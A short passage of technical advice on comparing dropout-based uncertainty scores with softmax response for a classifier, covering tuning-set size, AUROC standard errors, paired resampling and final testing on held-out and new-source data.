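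The tuning set must contain enough classifier errors to detect small differences in AUROC. A classifier that is 95% accurate makes about 100 errors on 2,000 examples, and an AUROC near 0.9 then has a standard error of roughly 0.01 to 0.02. In the image benchmark of Jaeger and colleagues, dropout raised AUROC by between 0.001 and 0.014. The two scores being compared rank the same examples, so resampling those examples and recalculating the difference each time gives a more precise comparison than two separate error bars.

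Trying many combinations of rate, placement and score also makes it likely that one will win by luck. The user should therefore compare only the chosen setting with softmax response on the final test set, at the coverage the system will use. If the classifier will meet data from new sources, the test set should include examples from those sources too.
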